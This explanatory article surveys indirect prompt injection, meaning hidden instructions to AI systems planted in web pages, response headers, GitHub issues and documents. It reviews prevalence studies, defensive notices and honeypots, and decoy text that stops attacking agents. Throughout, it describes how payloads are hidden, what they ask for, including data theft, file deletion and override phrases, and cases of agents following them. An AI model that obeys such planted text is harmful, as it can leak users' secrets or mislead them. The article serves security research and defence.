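# Indirect prompt injection in the wild: documented cases in web pages, documents and court filings

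## How text in a page or document can instruct an AI system

Indirect prompt injection means putting instructions for an AI system into content that the system will read while doing a task for someone else. The content can be a web page, an email, a calendar invitation, a scientific paper, a job application or a court filing. The person who writes the instructions doesn't need access to the system, only for someone's assistant to open the content. Security researchers call the planted text the payload. Payloads range from requests for a joke to instructions to send private files to a stranger.

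### One stream of text

The weakness comes from how these systems take in text. An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that receives text and predicts what should follow, one small piece (a "token") at a time. A company that builds a product on such a model writes standing instructions, the user adds a request, and the product fetches any outside material the request calls for. The model receives all of this as a single sequence. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that there is no "data" or "instructions" inside the model, only a next token to predict.

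David C's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless site executes them. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which guarantees that the database engine will never treat the visitor's entry as a command. Telephone engineers solved a similar problem. Old lines carried voices and control signals on one channel, so a caller could work the switch by whistling. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), that ended when a 1980s standard moved the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have no such separate channel, and David C thinks it quite possible that they will never have a complete fix.

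Current models receive text with labels that identify the operator's instructions, the user's words and the output of tools such as a web browser. These labels are supposed to determine which text takes priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well they work by wrapping identical passages in different labels and training a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. When the models were then given text written in the style of a user's request but labelled as tool output, the classifier mostly identified it as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an AI system that can act, for example by running commands) give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A passage's style apparently affects how a model treats it more than its label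 does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that labels, delimiters and written warnings help but do not amount to a hard boundary.

How much safeguards help is still unsettled, because the newest models resist injected instructions far better than older ones. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested its browser extension with an automated attacker. New safeguards cut the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%, but the company still called a rate of 1% a meaningful risk. For its later model Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

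Those are large gains, though the first figure is Anthropic's own. If one scenario in fifty were breakable, a random sample of 129 would still include no breakable scenarios about 7% of the time. More importantly, the tests measure how often the attacks that testers tried succeeded, whereas a parameterised query blocks SQL injection by design. Other developers also describe the problem as ongoing. OpenAI likens it to online scams that target people, which also keep changing, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not something one solves and moves on from.

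### A page about bins

For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a page that looked like a council notice about bin collections. It listed an annual subscription of £52 and different collection days for the north and south of the district. He also planted six instructions in the page for any AI assistant that might read it, one of which asked the assistant to tell the user that the subscription was free.

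Suppose that a resident asks an assistant to summarise this page. The assistant's software downloads the source code, which contains the words and the styling that sets their colour, size and position. A browser applies the styling, which keeps some of the words from appearing on the screen. The assistant may instead run the source through an extractor, a program that keeps the words and discards the styling, so white type on a white background becomes ordinary text. The model receives this text along with the operator's instructions and the resident's request. The text includes a line giving the price as £52 and, a little further down, an instruction to call the service free, with nothing to show that the instruction was invisible to residents. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, the summary will give the wrong price, and the resident won't be able to find out why by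 looking at the page.

Four of Saxton's six instructions reached the model: one in white text, one in a block hidden by the styling, one in a one-pixel element and one in plain view. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a source code comment and an image description.

The resident in this story has done nothing unusual. In direct injection, by contrast, the user types the overriding instructions into the system. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?*, an article on the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a car dealer's chatbot that a customer got to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar. The dealer declined to honour the sale. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user may be the victim. Google names emails, documents and calendar invites as carriers, and according to Gavish, an attack may not need a request from the user to trigger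 it.

### Where the text sits

A payload can be visible, but on the web it is usually hidden. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a survey of web pages, found about 70% of instances in parts of a page that browsers never display.

The simplest way to hide an instruction is to set it in the background colour or in type too small to notice, so that it stays in the file but readers don't see it. Authors can also push a passage outside the visible window or cover it with another element. Instructions can also go in comments, which are notes that programmers leave in the source code and browsers don't display, or in metadata, which are descriptive fields such as the summary a messaging app shows when someone shares a link. Response headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before the page itself, can hold them too. A site's administrator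 can add a header under a name such as "X-AI" and put any text in it. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* explains that this can work because a browser ignores such a header, but an agent's page-fetching tool may pass the entire response to the model. The article describes one header that tried to make the reply consist of the word "meow".

An instruction hidden from human readers has no effect if the AI system receives the page in a form that also leaves it out. Khodayari and colleagues distinguish between plain text, the page's source code, the full server response with its headers, and a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. An instruction in a comment is kept in the source code but lost from the plain text, while one in a header is kept only in the full response.

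Documents and emails can also carry hidden instructions. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Anthropic describes an email with instructions in white type, which an AI assistant would process but its user wouldn't see.

### Planted, read, followed, harmful

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early writers on the subject assumed that hostile instructions would come from the model's user. *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper by Greshake and colleagues, dropped that assumption in February 2023 and introduced indirect prompt injection under that name. They argued that retrieval, the fetching of outside documents for a model to draw on, lets in strangers' text alongside the user's and so "blurs the line between data and instructions". They tested the method on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot,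 which could read the open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page that the user could not see changed what the chatbot did. The paper lists an attacker's possible aims, including obtaining private data, committing fraud, spreading malware and slanting summaries, and notes that the method takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems. The attacks in the paper were demonstrations and had no real victims.

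Kaspersky's researchers looked for real-world uses of prompt injection by searching the open web for stock phrases that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and by going through the company's own collections of scam pages and emails. They found just under a thousand pages with the relevant wording. Those they judged to be injections fell into four groups: job seekers recommending themselves to screening software, companies advertising products, people protesting against generative AI, and social media users baiting accounts they took for bots. Vumetric's *Who uses LLM prompt injection attacks IRL?* (13 August 2024) reported the findings. Kaspersky found no scam page or spam email that used the technique for a malicious purpose, and called the more serious threats "largely theoretical" for now.

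That conclusion was reasonable given the researchers' data, but their search for stock phrases would miss any payload worded differently. They also left out images and disguised text because both are hard to detect. The conclusion held for a while, and in November 2025 OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) still reported no significant adoption by attackers.

Greshake and colleagues showed that an AI system can follow instructions in a page, and Kaspersky showed that pages containing such instructions exist. Neither result establishes whether these instructions have harmed anyone in the wild. Sorting cases by how far they got keeps these claims separate. "Planted" means the text exists in a page or file. "Read" means a deployed system (a product or internal tool in real use) took in the text. "Followed" means the system carried out the instructions, and "harmful" means someone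 suffered a loss.

A survey of pages can establish only that text was planted, because the crawler doesn't record which assistants later visited the page or in what form they received the text. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections, so Khodayari and colleagues had to review their matches partly by hand. A demonstration, by contrast, shows a system following instructions, but in a setting where nobody is harmed.

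Laboratory trials can measure how often a model follows an injected instruction after reading it. Khodayari and colleagues took payloads from real pages, gave the pages to 13 models and asked for a summary. They note that this tests only one component, and that a complete agent, with its own instructions, tools and safeguards, might do better or worse.

Following and harm come apart in ordinary use too. A favourite request among Kaspersky's bot-baiters was for a poem about tangerines, and an account that supplied one had followed a stranger's instruction at no cost to anybody except perhaps its owner's pride. (This counts as indirect injection, by the way, although it looks direct: the stranger is not the bot's user, the spammer is.)

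The middle stages are the hardest for outsiders to document, because what a system took in and what it did next normally appear only in its operator's logs. David C advises operators to keep such logs, if possible with the model's full input and output, so that they can spot an attack in progress. Few outsiders will see these logs, so a lack of public cases at the later stages is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

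### What the reading system may do

How much harm a payload can do depends heavily on what the system reading it can do. A summariser only produces text. If a payload takes it over, the user may get a false price or a biased recommendation, which can cost them money, but only if they believe the answer and act on it. An agent can act on the payload's instructions without a person doing either.

OpenAI compares two imagined cases. In one, a user asks an assistant to research apartments, and a payload in one of the listings makes it recommend that apartment over better ones. In the other, a user asks an agent to deal with overnight emails, and a payload in one of them makes it find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The method is the same in both, but the second agent could search a mailbox and send messages. Anthropic points out that browser agents can do even more,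 such as fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that any page or advertisement they load could carry a payload. Khodayari and colleagues single out customer-support agents because these agents are often connected to customer records and payment systems, so even a rare payload could matter.

David C turns this into a rule for designers, who should treat the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools as the possible impact of an injection. By that rule, the same text becomes more dangerous when the systems reading it have more powerful tools. Kaspersky's collection included a page with a request for any AI reader to run a command that erases a computer's files. The researchers classed it as a joke in 2024 because they thought nobody would be naive enough to give a model both internet access and full control of a machine. Two years later, Ye and colleagues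 used a similar set-up as a standard test, with an agent that summarises a web page and can also run commands on the computer where it works.

Developers respond by having a person approve the riskier steps. Google's assistant Gemini may ask for confirmation before it deletes a calendar event, and OpenAI's agent pauses before it completes a purchase. This works as long as the user reads the request before approving it. A stricter idea, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. This is safe, but it rules out much of what people want an email assistant to do.

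## How many public web pages carry instructions for AI systems

Planting is the only stage outsiders can count, because anyone can search the public web for suspicious text. Two large searches published in April 2026 used Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, with a new snapshot about once a month. Khodayari and colleagues found payloads on roughly 8 pages per million. Google compared several snapshots and reported a rise in malicious payloads, but published no counts.

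### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues had the computing power to process about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is one web server name and can carry thousands of pages.) They searched for fixed phrases because running a machine-learning detector over that much text would have taken too much computation.

The researchers collected phrases from research papers and published attacks and picked out recurring patterns, such as telling a model to drop its instructions or take on a new role. They then varied the wording, for example by replacing "instructions" with "commands", and ended up with 3,963 phrases. They searched for all of them at once using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which merges the phrases into one search structure so that the computer scans each page once instead of 3,963 times.

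The search found 27,860 matches on 999 hosts, many of them in tutorials, code examples and news stories about prompt injection. To remove these, the researchers grouped matches that had similar text in the surrounding 1,000 characters and appeared in similar parts of the page's code. They inspected a random 1,000 of the grouped matches to learn which kinds were harmless, then gave similar matches the same label. They also opened representative pages in a browser and read the remaining undecided matches individually. This left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The other 57% of matches were false alarms, and over 70% of the hosts had only false alarms.

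Payloads appeared on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages (about 8 per million) and 285 of 24.8 million hosts (about 11 per million). If the other half of the snapshot is similar, the full snapshot contains about 19,000 pages with payloads.

The paper's headline total is larger, at 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages, because it includes 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They scan numerical addresses, so they can reach servers that no web page links to. The researchers asked both services only for servers with a matching phrase. This was a sensible way to collect more examples, but it can't show how common they are, because the data leaves out servers without a match.

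The 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses had 12,075 instances, or about 10 per million. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study of the code-hosting site GitHub, gives the rate for the open web as about 13 per million. That figure comes from dividing 15,387, which is the wrong count for these addresses, by the same 1.2 billion.

The distortion is far worse for hosts. Censys supplied 1,700 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. One payload, an order to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. At least 733 of those 1,018 must have come from the two targeted searches, because Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts in all. Almost the same number of hosts (1,017) send a response header called "X-LLM", so the order is presumably in that header. One administrator with many servers, or one piece of server software, could account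 for all of them.

### Many pages, few owners

To see how much of the text was copied, Khodayari and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation, replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, and grouped texts whose significant words mostly overlapped. This reduced the 15,387 instances to 363 templates. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of all instances, and 144 occur only once. The most common template, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 instances.

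Some templates have spread from site to site, such as the request for random numbers, which turned up on 373 hosts. But five of the ten most common templates occur on only one or two hosts each, and together they account for 4,274 instances, or 28% of the total. One host alone has 2,180. An owner can put a line on every page by adding it once to the site's shared design, so the number of instances partly reflects how big a few sites are. The 285 Common Crawl hosts are a better guide to how many people do this, although one person can own several hosts.

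Much of the text probably comes from site operators. Just over half of the 15,387 instances are in response headers, which normally only an administrator can set. These instances don't fit the usual picture of an attack, in which a stranger inserts a payload into someone else's page, and screening visitors' comments would not remove them. Users may have written some of the rest. Khodayari and colleagues note that the concentration on a few hosts would fit large platforms such as job boards and marketplaces, where similar listings fill many pages.

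When the researchers compared the hosts with a ranking of web domains by popularity, payloads were rarer among the top 10,000 and most concentrated between ranks 100,000 and one million. Job boards, web hosting companies, shops and phone services had higher rates even among popular sites, while banks and airlines had low rates. Popular pages get more visits from people, and presumably from their assistants too, so a count that weights every page equally probably overstates how often an assistant would encounter a payload on a less popular site.

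### What the text asks for

The researchers grouped the payloads by meaning, using software that compares sentences, and two of them then labelled each group by its apparent purpose. The counts below cover all three data sources, so they show the mix of purposes in the collection, not how common each purpose is on the web.

| Apparent purpose | What the text asks for | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
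| Disruption | Useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition; now and then a destructive command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | That the system leave personal or copyrighted material alone | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Bot identification | A telltale word or action that gives away an automated reader | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | A new task with no evident aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | Praise, citations or links | 1,521 | 139 |
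| Data theft | The system's standing instructions, or secrets such as access keys | 13 | 10 |

A text can have more than one label, so the rows add up to 20,249, more than the 15,387 instances. Disruption and data protection overlap the most. Disruption appears on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts must have text under both labels. Khodayari and colleagues list disruption among the offensive purposes, but many of these owners seem to be using it to protect their content, by trying to spoil the output of whatever collects it.

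Few of the payloads look likely to worry a security team. In the disruption row, 8,469 instances are only requests for corrupted output, and 157 contain commands, such as one to delete a database. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the system's standing instructions and four target secrets. Reputation is a bigger category than data theft, with 1,521 instances, and a more commercial one. A single host accounts for 541 of those instances, with a notice repeated across its pages telling AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other.

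### Where the text sits and how long it stays

Browsers never display 10,779 of the instances, or 70%. More than two thirds of these (7,887) are in response headers. Another 675 are in code comments, 221 are in metadata, and 1,996 are in structured data, a machine-readable description of a page meant mainly for search engines. The targeted searches may have raised the 70% share somewhat, but even if all 3,312 instances they found were in headers, the share for Common Crawl alone would still be 62%.

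The remaining 4,608 instances were in ordinary page elements, where a browser could show them. Khodayari and colleagues opened these pages in January 2026 to test whether a person would see the text. Of the 2,939 instances they could check, only 236, or about one in twelve, were visible. Site owners mostly hid the text by giving it poor contrast with the background, covering it with other elements, or placing it outside the visible window, and they often combined these methods.

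Just over half of the payloads in this collection are in headers. A system whose page-fetching tool drops headers would never read those planted instructions, however badly it might have responded to them.

To find out how old the text was, the researchers looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. The archive had copies of 8,620 of them from about a year earlier, and 5,672 of those copies (65.8%) already contained a payload. The share was 77.3% for copies six months old and 93.1% for copies three months old. So the text on most of these pages, found in late 2025, goes back at least to October 2024, only two months after the report on Kaspersky's search, and wasn't a response to anything that happened in 2025.

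This method looks back from pages that had a payload in October 2025, so it misses any payload that someone planted in 2024 and removed a few months later. It shows that much of the text is old, but not that planted text tends to last.

By the January visit, about three months later, 1,583 of the 4,608 instances in ordinary page elements (34%) had gone, typically because a listing had expired or somebody had changed a form. The researchers reloaded the pages by hand in an ordinary browser, which catches sites that remove text for automated visitors but not sites that add text for them. A few of the missing instances may therefore still be shown to AI crawlers, so 34% is an upper bound. Text in headers may well last longer, since an administrator sets it once for a whole server, but the January check didn't cover headers.

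### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google's threat intelligence team instead studied what real attackers are trying to do. It also began by searching for common phrases, such as "if you are an AI". The team then used Gemini, Google's own model, to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the surrounding document or looked out of place. People reviewed the results. The team worked with the source code of pages and the plain text extracted from them, and its post doesn't mention response headers. Half of the payloads in the other collection were in headers, so the two searches may overlap less than you would expect from searches of the same archive.

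Most of what the team found fell into a few groups. Some were pranks, such as invisible text asking an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries. Google regards this as benign, though the same method could just as easily add false information. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, and one of these payloads seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other owners wanted AI systems to stay away, including one who set up a page of text that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

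In the malicious group, a small number of payloads were meant to steal data, and Google found these cruder than the rest. The example in its post looks like a site author's experiment. Security researchers had published much better methods of stealing data during 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them. Other malicious payloads were instructions for an assistant to delete the files on its user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

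This agrees fairly well with the table above, where data theft is the smallest category and commands are rare. But both teams searched the same archive for the same kind of phrase, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

Google then ran its search on several snapshots and found a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the best-known number from either study, but it is difficult to use because the post gives no counts for any category in either month and doesn't say how many pages the team searched. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report, says in its headline that Google analyzed two billion pages, but the post says only that each monthly snapshot contains two to three billion.

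A 32% increase could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Even if cases turned up independently, a rise from 25 to 33 would be well within what chance produces, and the starting count would have to be about 90 for a 32% increase to stand out clearly. Cases on the web don't turn up independently, since many can come from one site. One host in the data of Khodayari and colleagues had 2,180 instances, so if the team behind the post counted pages, one new site could account for the entire rise. Snapshots also differ in size, and the post doesn't say whether the team allowed for that.

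The increase may be real. Khodayari and colleagues take it as a sign that payloads may have become more common since their own snapshot, which is possible. But the rise covers only the malicious category over three months, and its starting level is unknown, so it can't be combined with the figure of 8 pages per million to get a rate for 2026.

It is also unclear how organised the activity is. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which published its own findings at about the same time, saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took templates shared across several domains as a sign of "organized tooling". That may be right for some payloads, since Khodayari and colleagues found one text, hidden in the same way, on 11 domains. But shared wording alone is weak evidence. The most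 common template is a request for random numbers, which makes nobody any money and could have spread just as well through people copying each other's joke or protest.

### Which way the errors push

Both searches looked for known phrases, so their counts are too low. Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound for this reason. Like Kaspersky's search, theirs can miss payloads that are in images, disguised, or worded differently from the listed phrases, and it can also miss payloads in other languages. They found that 99% of the payloads directly tell the model to abandon its task, but they searched for phrases that do this, so they were unlikely to find many other kinds.

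Nakibly and Babo provide some evidence of how much a phrase list can miss. They tried a similar list, with 3,721 phrases, on a month of GitHub posts. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by a repository's owner, 123 matches were left, of which only seven were real. Of the 116 false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match and 29 were people reporting or discussing a security problem. A different method, which looked for hidden text whatever its wording, produced 133 findings in new posts from June 2026. The gap between seven and 133 is wide, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the phrase test left out owners' posts and covered slightly different dates.

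If the web search caught only one payload in ten, the true rate would be about 80 pages per million, which is still fewer than one page in ten thousand. The search would have to have missed nearly all payloads for them to be common on ordinary web pages. By contrast, Nakibly and Babo mention a study that found injections in about 1% of résumés, over a thousand times the rate the search found on web pages.

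Any overcounting is probably small. The main possible source is the 7,887 matches in response headers, which Khodayari and colleagues accepted without review and which could include accidental matches. According to their breakdown by header name, however, all 7,887 were in headers with names such as "X-AI", "X-LLM" or "X-ChatGPT", where a phrase from the list seems unlikely to appear by accident. Giving similar matches the same label could also have let some false alarms through, since one wrong decision applies to the whole group.

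Google's second step can both raise false alarms and miss real attacks. Nakibly and Babo also used language models to sort their candidates, then read every remaining item themselves. They confirmed 32 of the 1,019 items their model had labelled as attacks, and found another 11 real attacks that it had given a more harmless label. Human review at Google should have removed most false alarms of this kind. The post doesn't specify what the reviewers looked at, so they may not have recovered payloads that Gemini had dismissed.

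Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or ask crawlers to stay out, which excludes most social media. Missing pages lower the count of payloads, but they lower the rate only if payloads are more common on them than elsewhere. They probably are, because Kaspersky's researchers had already found people on social media planting instructions for suspected bots, and a site owner who objects strongly to AI systems is likely to block crawlers as well as write messages to them. Google has seen payloads on social media and promised a separate study of them, but it doesn't appear to have published one yet.

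Sites that show a payload only to AI visitors also cause an undercount. Common Crawl records whatever a server sends to its crawler, so if a page shows its payload only to one company's agent, the archived copy won't contain it. A careful attacker has good reason to do this, because it hides the payload from security researchers as well. The undercount is therefore likely to be larger for malicious payloads than for pranks and protests, whose creators don't mind who finds them, but nobody has measured it on this scale.

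Even a perfect count of pages wouldn't show how often assistants encounter a payload, because assistants don't choose pages at random. One that did would have less than a 1% chance of encountering a payload in a thousand archived pages. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes a Cornell Tech preprint on which pages three open-source research agents retrieve. Platforms with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses, and within one topic a single such page came up in as many as 48% of the queries. A payload in a comment on that page would reach more assistants than the same payload on thousands of pages that nobody opens. The payload wouldn't need suspicious wording either, since the planted text in the preprint's simulated attacks read like ordinary advice.

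### A newer count, from GitHub

The most recent large scan covers only GitHub, where programmers store code, report problems in posts called issues, and propose changes in posts called pull requests. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and many projects now have AI agents that read incoming issues, label them and sometimes act on them. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, about 95 million, and added roughly 48 million older posts and comments from an archive.

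The researchers searched the source of GitHub posts for comments rather than phrases. GitHub doesn't display these comments, but an agent usually receives them. After the researchers filtered out routine markers from software tools, 4.9 million posts contained hidden text. A language model narrowed these to 34,448 that might address an AI system, and a stronger model narrowed them to 13,141. In 7,890 of those, all the hidden text came from a form that the project supplies to contributors, so the person who posted it hadn't written it. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 one by one and kept 2,281, or 16 per million posts searched.

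They describe this as comparable to the rate on the open web. Besides the problem with the figure of 13 per million, that comparison includes notes that projects leave for their own agents, for example to tell one agent that another has already taken on a task. These notes make up two thirds of the findings (1,519), and they don't belong in the count if indirect injection means instructions from a third party. Without them there are 762 findings, or about 5 per million, and even some of those are a team's settings for its own AI reviewer, such as a request to write in Japanese.

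Only 43 of the findings were attacks, about one in 3.3 million posts. They were more purposeful than most of what the web scans found. Nineteen were attempts to get an agent to reveal passwords, access keys or similar secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side task, and 8 to dictate its verdict on a post. More than half addressed a particular agent the project was running, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration.

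Attempts at theft seem to be much more common on GitHub than on the web. The search of web pages found them on 10 pages. Even if all ten were in Common Crawl, that is one in 120 million pages, against one in 7.5 million posts on GitHub. The difference in search method could explain part of this gap. The rest is probably because posts on GitHub are often read by agents that hold access keys and open every new issue within moments of its arrival, while someone who plants a request for keys on a web page doesn't know what will read it.

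Some of the 43 posts may not be the work of criminals. Six send their data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and the typical account behind an attack was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled, harmless tests but counted these six, reasoning that such services can also receive real secrets. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 posts were still online with the attack intact.

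In the study, the rate of findings in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June to 15.4 in September. Almost all of the increase came from projects' notes to their own agents, which went from 35 to 297 a month. Without those notes, the rate was 5.2 per million in June, about 11 in August and 5.3 in September. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them from one account on a single day, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

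## Site owners who plant instructions to deter or detect AI systems

Much of the planted text on the web is meant to protect the page it sits on. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 12,075 Common Crawl instances by who had probably written them, and attributed 9,731 (81%) to the site's operator. Another 2,124 were in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job listings, and only 220 were in comments and similar posts. The most common targets were crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages in bulk, sometimes to train language models.

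### Notices, challenges and honeypots

Some defensive payloads tell an AI system to leave material alone, and others try to make it reveal that it is an AI. The main kinds overlap, so the rows below don't add up to a total.

| Kind | What the owner wants | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Personal-information notice | No automated reuse of profiles, biographies and similar data | 2,141 | 1,501 |
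| Copyright notice | No copying of the work or training on it | 2,051 | 357 |
| Challenge | A given word or phrase in the system's reply | 2,499 | 228 |
| Honeypot | A revealing action, such as contacting a particular server | 598 | 18 |

Many notices combine licence terms with instructions meant to disrupt AI systems. One site owner's notice starts by ordering AI systems to drop earlier instructions, then puts all posts under a Creative Commons licence and forbids corporate scraping. Another declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. A third asks AI systems to stream a song "multiple billions of times" instead of learning from it. Polite notices are probably more common than this collection suggests, because the phrase search was more likely to find this kind of wording and Google reports many plain requests not to crawl a site.

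A challenge is a small task that a person would have no reason to do. Site owners put challenges in forums, support chats and sign-up forms, and conference organisers have tried them on peer reviewers. One job advertisement contains an instruction for AI assistants to begin the application by stating that they are bots, with a note for humans to ignore it. An applicant who reads the application before sending it will delete that statement, so the challenge mainly catches people who don't check.

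A honeypot contains an instruction for an AI system to do something that the site owner can log. In one example, the instruction is to request a page from a certain server and send the model's name and the sum of two numbers. The sum is not in the text, so a correct answer is good evidence that something understood the request and did the arithmetic.

In Monperrus's honeypot study, *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), pages on a personal website carried one of three payloads in white, one-pixel text for 11 days in April. Each payload told agents to open an address on the site that contained a code identifying the payload, and to include their own name in the address. The log recorded 48 outside requests, of which 11 included the code and none included both the code and a real name. Monperrus counts the 11 as partial successes and says OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, executed all three payloads.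 But the code was already in the planted address, and GPTBot left the name blank or sent the unfilled placeholder. A program that collects addresses from pages and opens them, without understanding the instructions, could have produced the same log.

Better evidence comes from GitHub. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes how the maintainer of a popular list of software tools for AI agents suspected that bots were writing many of the proposed additions. He added a visible note to the project's contribution guide, offering automated agents a faster process if they put three robot emoji in the proposal's title. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new proposals had the emoji. He judged that another eight came from bots, which would bring the share to about 70%.

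Deployed agents had evidently read the note and followed it. A few people may have added the emoji by hand to jump the queue, but that is unlikely to account for 21 of 40. Following the note fit the agents' task, since careful contributors are supposed to follow a project's guide, and it offered them faster handling. The maintainer

made that offer to get agents to identify themselves, and he now uses the missing emoji to pick out human contributors and deal with them first.

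Hidden instructions unrelated to the user's request may work much less often than related ones. The writer Eric Bailey hid an instruction involving the word "cabbage" in one of his articles. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* describes a test in which ChatGPT and Perplexity summarised the article with no visible effect from the instruction.

### One header on a thousand servers

Most of the payload-carrying response headers that Khodayari and colleagues collected are named "X-AI" (6,535 instances on 572 hosts) or "X-LLM" (1,022 instances on 1,017 hosts). Rarer names include "X-AI-License", on 32 hosts, and "X-AI-Overlords", on nine. A few operators address a particular company or product, with "X-OpenAI" or "X-ChatGPT". No web standard defines these names, so an agent's developer is not obliged to look for them.

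The instruction to repeat a fixed string forever appears on 1,018 hosts, presumably in the X-LLM header. If so, about a thousand servers send nearly identical text under the same header name, which suggests a shared origin. One company's settings file or a software default would keep the text uniform, while people who copy a joke from each other tend to change it or put it somewhere else on the page. Khodayari and colleagues don't name a shared origin, so this is an inference.

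The fact that each server has only one copy is weaker evidence, because most of these hosts came from Censys and Shodan, which may record only one page from each. The best test would be to look up who owns the addresses. Khodayari and colleagues have removed the addresses from the public data to avoid singling out sites, but other researchers can apply for access to the full set.

Defensive text may reflect fewer separate decisions by site owners than the host counts suggest. Khodayari and colleagues describe personal-information notices as spread across many sites, while copyright notices cluster on fewer. But of the 2,042 hosts in the collection, 1,501 carry personal-information notices and 1,018 carry the repeated-string order, so at least 477 must carry both. If all 1,018 do, one administrator's decision could account for two thirds of the hosts with personal-information notices.

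### Guidance, warnings and traps

A site owner who doesn't object to AI systems may still want to influence what they do, as with the page that asks AI tools for useful context. Google calls that instruction benign because the reader still gets a summary, but warns that an owner could use the same kind of instruction to send the reader to another website. An assistant that follows the helpful instruction has no obvious way to know when to refuse a harmful one.

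Security researchers use such instructions too. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, placed a notice to AI agents above the summary of its March 2026 report *Fooling AI Agents*. The notice tells them to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses, extract text from its images, or open the malicious links it lists. Like an attack, this is a third party's instruction to somebody else's AI system, but it is in plain view and protects the user, whose agent might otherwise act on one of the examples. It has a small drawback, because the report shows many of its payloads as screenshots, which an agent that obeys the notice can't describe in full.

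Google found a site whose owner had planted an instruction telling AI systems to open another page, which was endless. The trap works only on systems that follow the instruction, so it might catch an assistant working for one reader but won't catch a simple scraper that copies the first page and moves on.

### Text that stops an attacker's agent

Companies can also plant text for agents that break into their systems. Tracebit, a security company, sells decoy passwords and keys that raise an alarm when someone reads them. In *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit's researchers added to one of these decoys a short text on a subject that the attacking model or its provider would refuse to handle. When the agent reads the decoy, the text enters the model's input, and the refusal halts the attack. The model doesn't need to obey an instruction for this to work, although adding ordinary injection wording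 often helped.

The researchers built a mock company account on Amazon's cloud service, with about 300 resources and deliberate errors that opened ten routes of attack. They gave each agent a set of low-privilege keys and told it to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. The account had no decoys in the baseline runs and one decoy containing the text in the others. They scored 152 runs with five models.

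| Result, averaged over models | No decoy | Decoy with text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack route completed | 91% | 15% |
| Routes completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of baseline runs and in none of the runs with the text. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, completing at least one route in 22% of runs, down from 80%. Whenever an agent completed a route, it also set off the decoy's alarm.

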